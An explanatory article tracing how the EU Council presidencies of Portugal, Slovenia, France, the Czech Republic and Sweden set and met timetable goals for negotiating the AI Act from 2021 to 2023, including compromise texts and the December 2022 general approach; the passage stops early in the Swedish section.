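# The EU Council presidencies' timetable goals for the AI Act and what they achieved, 2021–2023

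## What a Council presidency can promise, and how to check it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that sets common rules for AI systems sold or used in the EU, with stricter duties for systems that could do more harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, but an amending law the Council approved in June 2026 postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

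The AI Act had to pass both the European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the 27 member states meet. The Council presidency, which involves chairing most Council meetings, passes to a different member state every six months. Six countries held it between the Commission's proposal and the political deal of December 2023: Portugal and Slovenia in 2021, France and the Czech Republic in 2022, and Sweden and Spain in 2023. Each began its term with a programme. To judge whether a government did what it had announced, readers need to know which steps a bill goes through and which of them the chair can influence.

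### From proposal to law

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission sends a proposal to Parliament and the Council. Each examines it separately, and both must approve the same text.

The text passes through three levels in the Council. National officials first go through it article by article in a working party, which for the AI Act was the Telecom Working Party (WP TELECOM in Council documents). More sensitive disputes go to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, which approves negotiating mandates and prepares the decisions of the ministers, who are the final level. Throughout, the presidency redrafts the Commission's proposal in response to governments' comments. Each redraft is called a compromise text, or a partial compromise text if it covers only some articles. The presidency may also give ministers a progress report,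 which describes the work done and the issues still open but does not commit any government to a text.

The Council usually sets out its position on a bill in a general approach, which it agrees before Parliament has voted and then uses as its negotiating mandate. The general approach is a political commitment. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains that it does not replace the Council's formal first-reading position.

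A general approach needs a qualified majority: at least 55 percent of member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, an abstention counts as a vote against. Blocking a text takes at least four countries, however large their populations. In practice, presidencies usually look for broader agreement than the rule requires.

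Parliament meanwhile prepares its own position. A lead committee votes on a report with amendments and on whether to open negotiations, and the full Parliament either lets that decision stand or votes on it. Once both sides have a mandate, they meet in trilogues, which are negotiating sessions between the Council presidency, Parliament's negotiators and the Commission. The presidency speaks for the Council there but must stay within its mandate. In slides for the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association for public affairs professionals, a speaker from the Council described that mandate as resting on strict instructions from national capitals. If the talks move beyond those instructions, the presidency must get a revised mandate.

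A deal in trilogue is a provisional agreement, which Parliament and the Council must still formally adopt. A presidency that ends its term with one has achieved a lot, but it has not yet passed a law, and sometimes the deal fails at this stage. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, a report on the 2019–2024 term, describes several cases. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the coordination of social security systems on 16 December 2021, and Coreper rejected it six days later. On 12 December 2023, three days after the AI Act deal, negotiators reached a provisional agreement on working conditions for people who work through digital platforms. It failed to win a qualified majority of governments, and the two sides had to negotiate a new one the following February.

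A first reading, the stage at which 86 percent of the term's 415 laws passed, has no deadline, so the best available yardstick is how long other bills took. Parliament's officials put the average at 20 months from the Commission's proposal to the signing of the law. The average rises to 24 months without the measures on Brexit, the pandemic and Ukraine that Parliament rushed through under an urgent procedure. Non-urgent bills that passed at first reading, as the AI Act eventually did, took 20 months on average. At these average speeds, a bill proposed on the same day as the AI Act would have been signed between December 2022 and April 2023, late in the Czech presidency or during the Swedish one.

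There were reasons to expect the AI Act to be slow. In Parliament, more than four committees gave opinions on it in addition to those in charge, which officials remarked was unusual. *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) studied 2,139 EU bills, passed or pending, from 1999 to 2024. Those that passed took 639 days on average, or 21 months, and one in ten took more than three years. Bills took longer if they were complex (measured by the number of recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of a bill), extended the EU's powers, or received a lot of newspaper coverage. Bills responding to a crisis moved faster. The AI Act was a regulation, however, which applies directly in every member state, and regulations tend to move faster than directives, which each country must write into its own law.

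### What the chair controls

The EU treaties contain very little about the presidency, and most of its powers come from the Council's internal rules and from habit. Häge (2021) distinguishes two of these powers in a review of the research, *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*. Scheduling power lets the presidency set meeting dates and agendas, allocate rooms and interpreters, and decide how long to spend on each item and when to send it up to ambassadors or ministers. Proposal-making power is control over the draft. The presidency keeps the single text from which everyone negotiates, and it hears each government's limits in private talks, known in Brussels as "confessionals".

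Other governments accept that a presidency will use its control of the agenda for its own ends. In the *Handbook of the Presidency* (2018), the Council's Secretariat tells incoming chairs that the order of business may reflect their political priorities, as well as deadlines and how ready each file is. It tells them to be neutral on substance. It adds that the presidency is "in the hands of the Council", meaning that member states decide procedural questions by simple majority and can overrule the chair.

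Much else is outside a presidency's control. The Commission decides when to make a proposal, so a major bill may arrive in the middle of a presidency's term. Governments decide whether they can accept a compromise text, and good drafting may not be enough to win their support. Parliament votes when it is ready, and a presidency cannot force it to vote sooner. A presidency can try to agree a timetable with Parliament. For the EU's migration and asylum laws, Parliament agreed a roadmap with five successive presidencies, from France to Belgium, with the aim of finishing before the 2024 European elections.

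Case studies show that the Council presidency can greatly affect how fast a bill moves, most visibly when the government holding it wants to slow things down. The British government had serious reservations about the working time directive and stalled it when it took the chair in 1992. In 1999 Germany held up the formal adoption of a directive on scrapped cars for most of its term while it gathered a blocking minority. There is also evidence that presidencies can speed bills up. Comparing six decisions, Häge found that presidencies scheduled more working party meetings, brought in ministers earlier and started trilogues sooner when a bill was one of their priorities.

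These cases were unusually contested, though, and the effects found in statistical studies are more modest. Häge used the length of working party meetings to measure attention across all policy areas from 1995 to 2014. In most areas, the change from one presidency to the next accounted for 10 to 35 percent of the variation over time in their share of meetings. Häge acknowledges in a review that some of this may reflect events that happened to coincide with a presidency's term. The measure also doesn't capture whether laws passed. Warntjen, whose work the review covers, studied the adoption of environmental bills between 1984 and 2003, using party manifestos as a stand-in for presidency priorities. Governments that cared more about the environment tended to get a higher share of the pending environmental bills adopted during their terms.

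*Can we do what we say we will do?* (Cross and Vaznonytė, 2020) is the study most directly about announced goals. It found that the weight a presidency gives a policy area in its stated goals affects how efficiently the Council legislates in that area, regardless of the Commission's priorities. The size of the effect depends on how effective the presiding country's government is. Announced goals therefore seem to be informative about the Council's legislative efficiency, but because the result covers whole policy areas, it cannot show whether a particular government advanced a particular bill.

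Bressanelli and colleagues found that bills on the Commission's priority list took longer than others, perhaps because controversial bills are the ones that need a push. Bills that national leaders named at their summits moved faster early on, but this effect was gone by about two and a half years after the proposal.

### Where governments state their goals

Presidencies work in groups of three, called trios, which share an eighteen-month programme. The six AI Act presidencies came from three different trios. A trio programme carries more collective weight than any other statement of goals because three governments have to agree on it. It is also the vaguest, because they write it up to eighteen months before some of the work begins. Germany, Portugal and Slovenia published their programme in June 2020, ten months before the AI Act proposal, so they could only say they looked forward to following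 up an earlier Commission policy paper on AI.

Within that frame, each government writes its own six-month programme. EUSTRAT's *How EU Council pandemic-trio-presidency fosters artificial intelligence* (2021) explains that these programmes have a short part setting out the government's chosen priorities and a much longer part that mostly follows an inherited agenda of bills already on the table or due from the Commission. Almost any live bill will appear in the longer part, so it matters more whether the government chose to list it among its priorities. That choice is worth taking seriously because, according to Vaznonytė's *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU* (2020), the attention an issue gets in these programmes is best explained by how much the government itself cares about it.

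The third source, drier but often more useful, is the set of indicative agendas that an incoming presidency must draw up for every ministers' meeting in its six months. Grahnlaw's *European Union* (2009) quotes the rule under its older numbering. The agendas are due at least a week before the term begins and should show "the legislative work and operational decisions envisaged". Portugal's, the Council of the EU's *Draft agendas for Council meetings, during the first semester of 2021* (2020), are dated 23 December 2020, so Portuguese officials wrote them four months before the AI Act was proposed.

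Spain's *Draft agendas for Council meetings during the second semester of 2023* (Council of the EU, 2023) shows how exact the format can be. Under each meeting date, Spanish officials listed the bills and labelled each one. They planned a "progress report" on the EU's budget rules for 17 October and a "general approach" on the voting rights of EU citizens living in another member state for 15 November. Other bills were listed only for a "policy debate", in which ministers talk but decide nothing. The mark "(poss.)" indicates a meeting that may not happen, such as a July budget session that Spain would convene only if ambassadors failed to agree first. An agenda entry gives a milestone and a date, but it is only a plan, and the presidency can change it without explanation.

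Ministers' remarks have the least official standing but can be the most precise. A month before Slovenia's term, its minister for public administration told a conference which milestone the government aimed to reach and by when, in more definite terms than the trio programme. But such remarks are often recorded only in someone else's paraphrase, and ministers at conferences have good reason to sound ambitious. Where a remark and a programme differ, the programme is the better guide to what the government as a whole had agreed to.

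### How much a goal commits a government to

A Council presidency's stated aims can commit it to almost nothing or to a great deal, depending mainly on how many other people have to agree.

| Stated aim | What has to happen by the end of the term | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make progress | Nothing definite | Nobody |
| Progress report | The presidency presents a note to ministers | Nobody; the presidency writes it |
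| General approach | Ministers adopt a common position | A qualified majority of governments |
| Open negotiations | A first trilogue takes place | Governments and Parliament, each with a mandate |
| Conclude negotiations | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement | Parliament's negotiators, and enough governments to back the deal |

A goal is testable only if it names a milestone. The deadline is the last day of the presidency's six-month term unless the government gives another date. The goal counts as met if the milestone was reached by the deadline. It counts as partly met if the government delivered an identifiable part of what it had announced, such as a compromise text for half the articles when it had promised one for the whole bill. Otherwise it counts as missed, even if the next presidency reached the milestone a few weeks later.

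Soft verbs make a presidency's promises harder to check. A government that "aims to reach" a general approach has still named an outcome, so it is fair to ask whether it reached one, but a government that will "continue work towards" a general approach has promised only more work.

A presidency can hardly fail to keep the second kind of promise. Almost the only outcome at the end of its term that would contradict "make progress on the AI Act" is six months without any work on the file, and the presidency can prevent that by itself because it convenes the meetings. It also writes the progress report that records them.

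A simple count of hits and misses therefore favours cautious governments. A government that promised a general approach and fell just short scores a miss, even though it may have moved the bill much further than one that met a promise of "progress" by holding two meetings. Timing also distorts the count, because a government that inherits a nearly finished text can safely promise more than one that receives a new proposal halfway through its term.

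## Portugal and Slovenia: first discussions and the first progress report, 2021

Portugal took over the Council presidency on 1 January 2021, almost four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so its government had to plan for the bill without having seen it. Slovenia followed on 1 July and was the first country to have the text for its full term.

### What Portugal announced

Portugal set no milestone for an AI law in its six-month presidency programme. The closest it came was a mention of "the required follow-up" to the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, the Commission's 2020 policy paper on options for regulating AI. The programme also mentions AI in its plans for public administration, research and the courts. The chapter on telecommunications, the policy area that would later take charge of the bill, covers 5G networks, cybersecurity and submarine cables, but not AI.

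The Portuguese government sounded much bolder on its website. On 29 January, *Portugal bets on the first European law for artificial intelligence* (2021) announced that the country would "focus on the adoption of the first EU law" on AI. Taken literally, this meant that Parliament and the Council would approve a law within five months, although the Commission had not yet proposed one. "Focus" could also mean that Portugal promised only to give the law attention. Portugal could only have kept this weaker promise, so the announcement is better treated as publicity than as a target.

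Portugal's working plan was more realistic. In the indicative agendas that the Council of the EU circulated in December 2020, Portuguese officials provisionally scheduled a "progress report" on a "Proposal on artificial intelligence (exact title to be confirmed)" for the telecommunications ministers' meeting of 4 June 2021. This was Portugal's only testable goal, and it depended on the Commission publishing the proposal in time.

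### Ten weeks with the bill

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April, ten weeks before Portugal's presidency ended. That was too little time to agree a general approach. The Council needed almost a year to agree one on NIS 2, a cybersecurity directive proposed in December 2020. Portugal could, however, get national officials started on reading the text.

The Commission presented the bill to the Telecom Working Party on 22 April, the day after publishing it. On 6 May officials went through the Commission's impact assessment, which analysed the problem and the policy options. In three more meetings, on 20 May, 28 May and 9 June, they looked at selected parts of the bill: the requirements for high-risk AI systems, the transparency duties, the codes of conduct, the definition of an AI system and the law's scope. Portugal also held a workshop on 8 June about the bill's basic design, including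 why the Commission wanted one law for all sectors, how it would fit with existing laws such as the data protection regulation (GDPR), and what role technical standards would play.

Portugal had planned for telecommunications ministers to discuss the AI Act in June, but when they met on 4 June, the Commission only gave them information on it under "any other business", according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 4 June 2021* (2021). It did the same for a proposal on digital identity, for which Portugal had planned a progress report or a debate. Home affairs ministers held the first exchange of views on the AI Act four days later, and it was about policing. The Council of the EU's *Justice and Home Affairs Council, 7-8 June 2021* (2021) records that they wanted legal certainty for police forces, so that police could keep using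 new tools against crime, and full protection of fundamental rights.

Portugal finished the first progress report on the AI Act, addressed to Coreper, on 18 June. In the report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), Portuguese officials described general support for the bill's aims and for its approach in the parts discussed so far, but said that discussions were "still at a very early stage" and that governments had sent very little in writing. Most governments had stressed that they needed time to work out a position on such a technical and wide-ranging bill.

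The note recorded two complaints that mattered later. Some governments thought the definition of an AI system was broad enough to cover traditional software, and many found the requirements for high-risk systems somewhat vague and wanted practical guidance for businesses. Late translations of the proposal also delayed the consultation of two EU advisory bodies.

Portugal partly met its goal. It produced a progress report within its term, but two weeks later than planned and for ambassadors instead of ministers. The government can hardly be blamed for much of this, because a report ready for 4 June could have covered only four working party meetings, and the first was little more than a presentation.

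### What Slovenia aimed for

The Slovenian Presidency of the Council of the EU listed the AI Act among the chosen priorities in its programme, where it said it would focus on "making progress in negotiations". In the telecommunications chapter, it promised to "try to make as much progress as possible". These goals can't be tested because neither names a milestone.

Slovenia was less cautious about several other digital bills, for which it named milestones in the same chapter. The table compares its wording on six bills with where each stood when telecommunications ministers met on 3 December. The outcomes come from the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 3 December 2021* (2021) and from a longer reprint of the same results, IEU Monitoring's *EU-wide cybersecurity rules*.

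| Bill | Year proposed | Slovenia's stated aim | Position on 3 December 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Governance Act | 2020 | Reach a general approach or begin talks with Parliament | Political deal with Parliament on 30 November |
| NIS 2 directive | 2020 | Reach a general approach or start talks with Parliament as quickly as possible | General approach agreed that day |
| Roaming Regulation | 2021 | Maximum progress towards a general approach, or begin talks with Parliament | In trilogue, with the next meeting due on 8 December |
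| ePrivacy Regulation | 2017 | Continue talks with Parliament | Still in trilogue |
| European Digital Identity | 2021 | Maximum progress | Progress report |
| AI Act | 2021 | As much progress as possible | Progress report and a partial compromise text |

Slovenia met its goal for NIS 2 and exceeded its goal for the Data Governance Act, a law on sharing and reusing data, by completing talks with Parliament that it had promised at most to open. Both bills had been proposed four to five months before the AI Act, and Portugal had already updated ministers on both in June.

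A proposal's age doesn't explain everything, however, because the Commission proposed the roaming bill in the same year as the AI Act, and negotiators were already in trilogue on it by December. But that bill mainly extended a scheme that governments already supported, and the existing rules were due to expire in June 2022. The AI Act had neither advantage. Slovenia seems to have named milestones when it expected to reach them, so its vagueness about the AI Act looks like a deliberate judgement that a general approach was unlikely.

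The evidence from outside the programme is more mixed. Boštjan Koritnik, Slovenia's minister for public administration, was interviewed at POLITICO's AI Summit on 31 May. EUSTRAT wrote the next day that Slovenia had until December to agree a joint position of the member states, known in the Council as a general approach, so that negotiations with Parliament could start. This is weak evidence of a promise, because EUSTRAT paraphrased the interview loosely and did not quote Koritnik on the deadline. He may have been setting a goal, expressing a hope or just describing the timetable. Four days after the interview, he presented Slovenia's priorities to the other telecommunications ministers. The Slovenian government's *Minister Boštjan Koritnik presents priorities of Slovenian Presidency at EU Telecommunications Council* (2021) gave the focus as "the progress of the negotiations" and included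 no milestone.

Slovenia's indicative agendas are firmer evidence. In the Council of the EU's *Draft agendas for Council meetings, during the second semester of 2021* (2021), dated 1 July, Slovenian officials listed the AI Act for 3 December as "General approach / Progress report". So they thought a common position was possible, which makes EUSTRAT's account more plausible, but they also allowed for the possibility of only a progress report. For the digital identity bill, they listed only a progress report. The agendas were a poor forecast in at least one other case. Officials had listed NIS 2 for a short update at that meeting, but ministers agreed a general approach on it.

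### Five months of meetings

Slovenia described its work in a second progress report, dated 22 November and titled, like Portugal's, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021). The report lists eight working party meetings between 6 July and 16 November. The working party met less often than under Portugal, which had held five meetings in seven weeks, but it covered more of the bill. The Commission presented the whole text, and governments gave their first reactions to all of it.

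Slovenia also ran five online workshops that followed the agendas of the working party meetings, so that experts in national capitals could ask detailed questions. It held another on 30 September for justice and home affairs specialists. They discussed the bill's cost to police forces, its effect on the products available to police, and real-time remote biometric identification (identifying people from a distance as they pass, for example by their faces).

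In October telecommunications ministers held their first in-depth debate on the AI Act, in a half-day video conference on this bill alone. It probably took place on 14 October, the date on the meeting's own page, the Council of the EU's *Informal video conference of telecommunications ministers, 14 October 2021* (2021), although Slovenian officials dated it 15 October in their progress report. Ministers backed a single law for all sectors, but they wanted more work on its scope, definitions and rules for law enforcement, and they worried about the burden on small companies. Koritnik, who chaired the meeting, called the bill a top priority in the digital area and warned of "substantial work ahead". Slovenia also set itself a new testable goal, to present a compromise proposal in November.

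On 5 October Slovenia asked governments for written comments and drafting suggestions on the first 29 of the bill's 85 articles, and 18 of the 27 member states replied. Since nine governments did not comment on even about a third of the bill, ministers probably could not have agreed a common position on the whole text two months later.

### The first partial compromise text

Slovenia's redraft, dated 29 November, covered Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III. These parts determine what the law applies to, which uses of AI it bans and which it treats as high-risk.

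Slovenia narrowed the law by explicitly excluding national security, and by excluding AI systems used only for research and development. It also tightened the definition of an AI system in response to the complaint that Portugal had recorded in June. To count as AI, a system now had to be able to work out how to achieve objectives set by humans through "learning, reasoning or modelling", which was meant to leave out traditional software.

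Slovenia widened two of the proposed bans and loosened a third. The Commission had proposed to ban social scoring, meaning the rating of people by their behaviour or personal characteristics, by public authorities, and Slovenia extended the ban to private companies. It also widened the ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to include those caused by their social or economic situation. It loosened the restrictions on real-time biometric identification by adding to the purposes for which the police could use it and letting others use it on their behalf.

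Slovenia also changed the list of high-risk uses. It added digital infrastructure and environmental protection, removed crime analytics, and narrowed the entry on systems that law enforcement uses to detect deepfakes.

The redraft also contained the first article on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can serve many different purposes. The Commission's proposal assigned duties according to a system's intended purpose, which suits a tool for screening job applicants better than a system that others can build into many kinds of products. Under Slovenia's redraft, anyone who gave a general-purpose system a specific purpose and put it on the market or into service for that purpose would count as its provider and take on the provider's duties. Slovenia reasoned that the original developer might have little or no influence over whether the finished product complied.

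Much of the bill remained unsettled. Governments objected that some requirements for high-risk systems were too strict, such as the rule that data sets must be complete and free of errors, which officials described as almost impossible to meet in most cases. Other disputes concerned how to divide duties among the companies that build, sell and use a system, the cost of compliance and the size of fines for small firms, and possible conflicts with existing EU law. Portugal's June report and Slovenia's November report both record, in nearly the same words, the complaint that the high-risk requirements were vague, so the Council had made little headway on that point.

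### How Slovenia's goals fared

Slovenia met its October goal a day early. The compromise text covered only a small part of the bill, but the government had asked for comments in order to write only a partial text. It also met the goal in its agendas when ministers received a progress report on 3 December, which was the easier of the two options it had given itself.

If Slovenia aimed for a joint position by December 2021, it missed that goal by a year. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*, ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December 2022. To meet the goal, they would have had to agree within eight months of the proposal, four months faster than they did on NIS 2. Negotiations with Parliament still would not have started straight away, because Parliament had not yet settled which committee should lead on the bill.

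Koritnik judged the term by the least demanding of these goals. "We aimed to make as much progress as possible", the minister said on 3 December in a statement reprinted by IEU Monitoring, and was happy that Slovenia had produced the first partial compromise. That claim is fair, since the redraft gave France a text to continue from. However, Koritnik overstated what Slovenia had done by saying that the compromise covered the requirements for high-risk AI. The redraft changed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, but Slovenia still listed the requirements for those systems among its unresolved issues.

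## France and the Czech Republic: reaching a common Council position, 2022

France had a redraft of the AI Act's first seven articles when it took over the Council presidency on 1 January 2022. By the end of the year, when the Czech Republic finished its term, all 27 governments had approved a common position on the whole bill. Unlike France, its partner in a presidency trio with Sweden, the Czech Republic had set a date for its goal.

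### What France announced

The French presidency's programme, *Recovery, Strength and a Sense of Belonging*, set no milestone for the AI Act. France made "reliable human-centred artificial intelligence" a priority and promised to "continue examination of the regulation". It wanted a "balanced regulatory framework enabling innovation to flourish" that also protected fundamental rights.

This goal is not testable, and its wording is little guide to how France saw the AI Act in particular, because France was vague about nearly everything in the same chapter. It would "push forward" the negotiations on NIS 2, "continue work" on digital identity and "begin work" on the Data Act, a law on data access and use. Slovenia, by contrast, had named milestones for other digital bills.

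In the indicative agendas that the Council of the EU circulated in December 2021, French officials listed the AI Act for the telecommunications ministers' meeting of 3 June 2022 as "(évent.) Orientation générale / rapport sur l'état des travaux/Échange de vues" ("(possibly) general approach / progress report / exchange of views"). They listed the next item, the digital identity bill, for a general approach or a progress report, but without the "possibly". French officials therefore seem to have doubted from the start that they could get a common position on AI by June.

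Cédric O, the French minister responsible for digital affairs, told a parliamentary committee on 25 January that France wanted provisional agreements within its term on the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two laws on online platforms. He merely mentioned the AI Act at that hearing, according to the European Parliament (2022). On 10 February he told Parliament's special committee on AI that the Commission's proposal was "balanced" and that France would work to move it forward in the Council, but he gave no date.

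### The first full draft

French officials began with a meeting on 11 January to discuss Slovenia's partial text. They then redrafted the other 78 articles in instalments, which the Telecom Working Party discussed at nine meetings between 18 January and 17 May. A further meeting on 7 April, held jointly with justice and home affairs experts, covered policing. In total there were eleven meetings in just over four months, compared with eight in Slovenia's term.

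France described this work in a progress report dated 16 May, which went to ambassadors and then to ministers. Much of the redrafting made the law easier to comply with. France relaxed the data quality requirements, which governments had told Slovenia were almost impossible to meet, and required providers to manage only the risks they could realistically address. It exempted the smallest companies from setting up a quality management system, one of their main costs. The new text also let companies test AI systems in real-world conditions, in some cases without supervision. In urgent cases, police could use a high-risk system that had not gone through the normal conformity checks and ask for authorisation afterwards.

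France left five groups of issues open. Some governments still thought the definition of AI was too broad to distinguish it from traditional software, a complaint that Portugal had recorded a year earlier, and feared that the high-risk category would include harmless systems. The other four groups were:

- whether enforcement was too decentralised
- the rules for law enforcement and the meaning of "national security"
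- the Commission's power to update the lists of AI techniques and high-risk uses
- overlaps with other laws, such as the GDPR

Ministers reviewed progress on 3 June. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that France emphasised support for innovation and the use of AI in industry. France then combined its own and Slovenia's instalments into a single text, which officials discussed on 17 June, according to Agence Europe's *French Presidency of EU Council clarifies possibilities of use for biometric recognition*. This text was the Council's first complete draft of the law and came almost fourteen months after the Commission's proposal.

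France therefore delivered a progress report, one of the less demanding outcomes on its agenda. The full draft was a bigger achievement, and France had not promised it.

### Why there was no general approach in June

The simplest explanation is that the text wasn't ready. On 6 May, officials put progress reports for the June ministers' meeting on the agenda of the next working party meeting, which was also due to examine the articles on governance and market surveillance, according to the Council of the EU's *Convocation et ordre du jour provisoire* (2022). Governments did not discuss France's new rules on general-purpose AI until 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

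Later that year, Czech officials sent out their final text 25 days before ministers adopted it. On the same schedule, France would have needed a final text by 9 May, but it had not finished its first draft by then.

France's other digital priorities may have contributed, but the evidence is weaker. France inherited negotiations with Parliament on NIS 2, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and Agence Europe's *French Presidency’s priorities centre around DSA, DMA, and cybersecurity* (2022) put these ahead of AI. The timetable for the Digital Markets Act was tight. eco, a German internet industry association, relayed a report that negotiators would meet on 11 January and 15 February and might reach a deal on 29 March. France did get a deal on that law, and *France at the head of the Council* (Maurice, Ducretet-Pajot and Amaouche Recchia, 2022) included it in a review of the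 French presidency.

The negotiations on the platform laws must have taken up some of the minister's time. But other working parties handled the Digital Services Act, and the Telecom Working Party met more often on the AI Act than it had under Slovenia's presidency. French officials did not mention the platform laws in their progress report as a reason for delay.

The French presidential election may also have been a factor. According to Institut Jacques Delors (2025), the campaign shortened France's term, with restrictions from about mid-March that would disrupt ministers' involvement. But officials still met on the AI Act on 22 March, 7 April and 28 April, so the election did not stop the technical work.

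### The Czech goal

The Czech government set its goal before its term began. On 17 June, the day officials discussed the French draft, the government circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022). The paper refers to the Czechs' "declared ambition of reaching a General Approach at the December Telecom Council meeting". The word "declared" suggests that they had already announced this goal elsewhere.

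The indicative agendas that the Council of the EU published on 1 July confirm the goal. Czech officials listed the AI Act for 6 December only as "General approach". They were less confident about the Data Act, which they listed as "Progress report / General approach". Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitisation, also told Parliament's committees of a clear aim to secure a Council position on the AI Act, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal.

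The Czech goal was the most demanding that any of the first four presidencies set for the bill in its official plans. Yet AI was not among the presidency's five main priorities, which included Ukraine, energy security and defence. France had called AI a priority but had not named a milestone.

### From options to a common position

Czech officials first asked governments to choose between specific options on four disputes: the definition of AI, the high-risk category, enforcement and national security. On the definition, for example, governments could return to the Commission's version, keep the current one, limit it to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, or limit it to machine learning alone. The answers guided the next draft.

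Most of the dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), the note sent to ministers with the final text. The date of the final text is from Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022).

| Date in 2022 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 17 June | Czech officials circulate the options paper |
| 5 July | Working party debates the options |
| July | Second compromise text, with comments due by 2 September |
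| 22 and 29 September | Working party discusses the third text |
| 19 October | Fourth text |
| 25 October and 8 November | Working party discusses the fourth text |
| 11 November | Final text |
| 18 November | Coreper unanimously sends the text to ministers without changes |
| 6 December | Ministers adopt the general approach |

The numbering starts from the French draft, which counts as the first compromise text.

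The Czech Republic met its goal on the day it had named. Ministers adopted the general approach unanimously, as the Council of the EU later recorded, although a qualified majority would have been enough. Germany agreed at Coreper but still hoped for some detailed changes, according to Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022), and it attached a statement to the general approach.

Even a determined presidency could fail to reach a common position. In December 2022 the Czech government also took a compromise on platform work to ministers, but it did not get enough support.

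### How the main disputes ended

Governments narrowed the definition of AI to systems developed through machine learning or through logic- and knowledge-based approaches. This was close to the third of the four options in the June paper. They also deleted the annex listing AI techniques, which the Commission could have amended by itself unless Parliament or the Council objected. These changes mostly settled the dispute, though the Commission could still specify and update the techniques later through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under the supervision of national officials.

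The Czech presidency added an exemption to the high-risk category. The French draft classified a system as high-risk if its use appeared on the law's list. Under the general approach, a listed system would not be high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the relevant decision or action. A program that only reformats job applications might qualify for the exemption, while one that ranks the applicants probably would not. The exemption's scope depended largely on how regulators would read "purely accessory", and in the July draft Czech officials proposed that the Commission clarify the term through implementing acts.

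Governments also changed the list of high-risk uses. They kept Slovenia's decisions to drop crime analytics and add digital infrastructure, then removed police detection of deepfakes and checks on whether travel documents are genuine, and added life and health insurance. The Commission would be able to remove uses as well as add them, subject to conditions that protect fundamental rights.

General-purpose AI was the clearest case of postponement. France had proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency kept the principle but left a later implementing act to specify how the requirements would apply. The Commission could adopt that act only after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. According to the Council's note, this route would leave governments the final say. It also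 let them agree on a position without agreeing on what developers would have to do, and the question came back in the talks with Parliament.

Some governments wanted more centralised enforcement. The June paper included the option of letting the Commission investigate cases directly in exceptional circumstances. National authorities remained in charge, and the November note listed more modest measures: a stronger AI Board to advise and coordinate those authorities, EU testing facilities and a pool of independent experts.

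Slovenia had removed "remote" from the term "remote biometric identification" because governments found it confusing. Governments later worried that without the word, the rules would also cover fingerprint checks, according to PYMNTS's *EU Council Nears Common Position On AI Act* (2022). In October the Czech presidency put the word back and defined the term as identifying people from a distance without their active involvement.

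### Would more time have helped?

Business groups complained that the Czech government was rushing. In the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), dated 7 November, companies and academics asked ministers to put the quality of the text ahead of the number of bills they concluded. They argued that the December deadline was keeping the Council from discussing key questions thoroughly, and that leaving those questions to implementing acts would prolong legal uncertainty. On 1 December, the confederation wrote in its *BusinessEurope Statement on Potential AI Act General Approach* (2022) that all major European business federations shared its concerns.

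The rules on general-purpose AI support the signatories' point about postponement. The signatories were also right that the Council could have taken longer, since Parliament's committees were not due to vote until early 2023 and negotiations could not have started in December. The Czech government had chosen the deadline, but by the time of the letter it had little room to change course. The working party held its last discussion of the text the day after the letter, and Czech officials sent out the final version three days later.

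It is less clear that a few more weeks would have produced better answers. The working party had been discussing the definition of AI since May 2021, under four presidencies. For general-purpose AI, governments wanted an impact assessment first, which more drafting meetings could not have replaced. Besides wanting a slower process, the signatories asked the Council to drop the section on general-purpose AI. Governments that agreed with them could have tried to form a blocking minority, but none voted against the text.

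### What the Czech presidency inherited

The Council reached a general approach 594 days after the Commission's proposal, about as long as an average bill takes from proposal to signing. The last 158 of those days, just over a quarter, fell under the Czech presidency.

Much of the final text predated the Czech presidency. Slovenia had introduced the ban on social scoring by private companies and the exclusion of AI used only for research. France had eased the data requirements, strengthened the AI Board and introduced the rules on real-world testing. The four disputes in the options paper also came largely from France's list of open issues, and Czech officials wrote that they had based their work on the French progress report.

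The Czech presidency got governments to decide, or agree to postpone, the questions that its predecessors had left open. That took five months, even with a complete draft to start from. France had taken about as long to write most of that draft, so a presidency that started with only Slovenia's seven articles would probably have run out of time.

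## Sweden and Spain: opening and closing the negotiations with Parliament, 2023

When Sweden took over the Council presidency on 1 January 2023, the Council had a negotiating mandate, but talks could not begin until Parliament settled its own position on the AI Act. They had formally begun by the time Spain took over on 1 July. Spain had six months to finish them before Belgium took over, with European elections due in June 2024.

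### What Sweden announced

Swedish officials first set out their plans on 6 December 2022, the day ministers adopted the general approach. They told the other telecommunications ministers that they would work on the AI Act trilogues, according to *Verslag formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*, a report to the Dutch parliament by the ministers Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2022).

The Swedish Presidency of the Council of the EU (2023) was more exact in its programme, promising to "initiate negotiations with the European Parliament and advance them as far as possible". Sweden did not aim to finish the talks. Opening them required a first trilogue by 30 June, so that part of the promise is testable, but "as far as possible" is not. Sweden used nearly the same formula for the Data Act and the digital identity bill, so the wording is weak evidence of how it rated the AI Act's chances.

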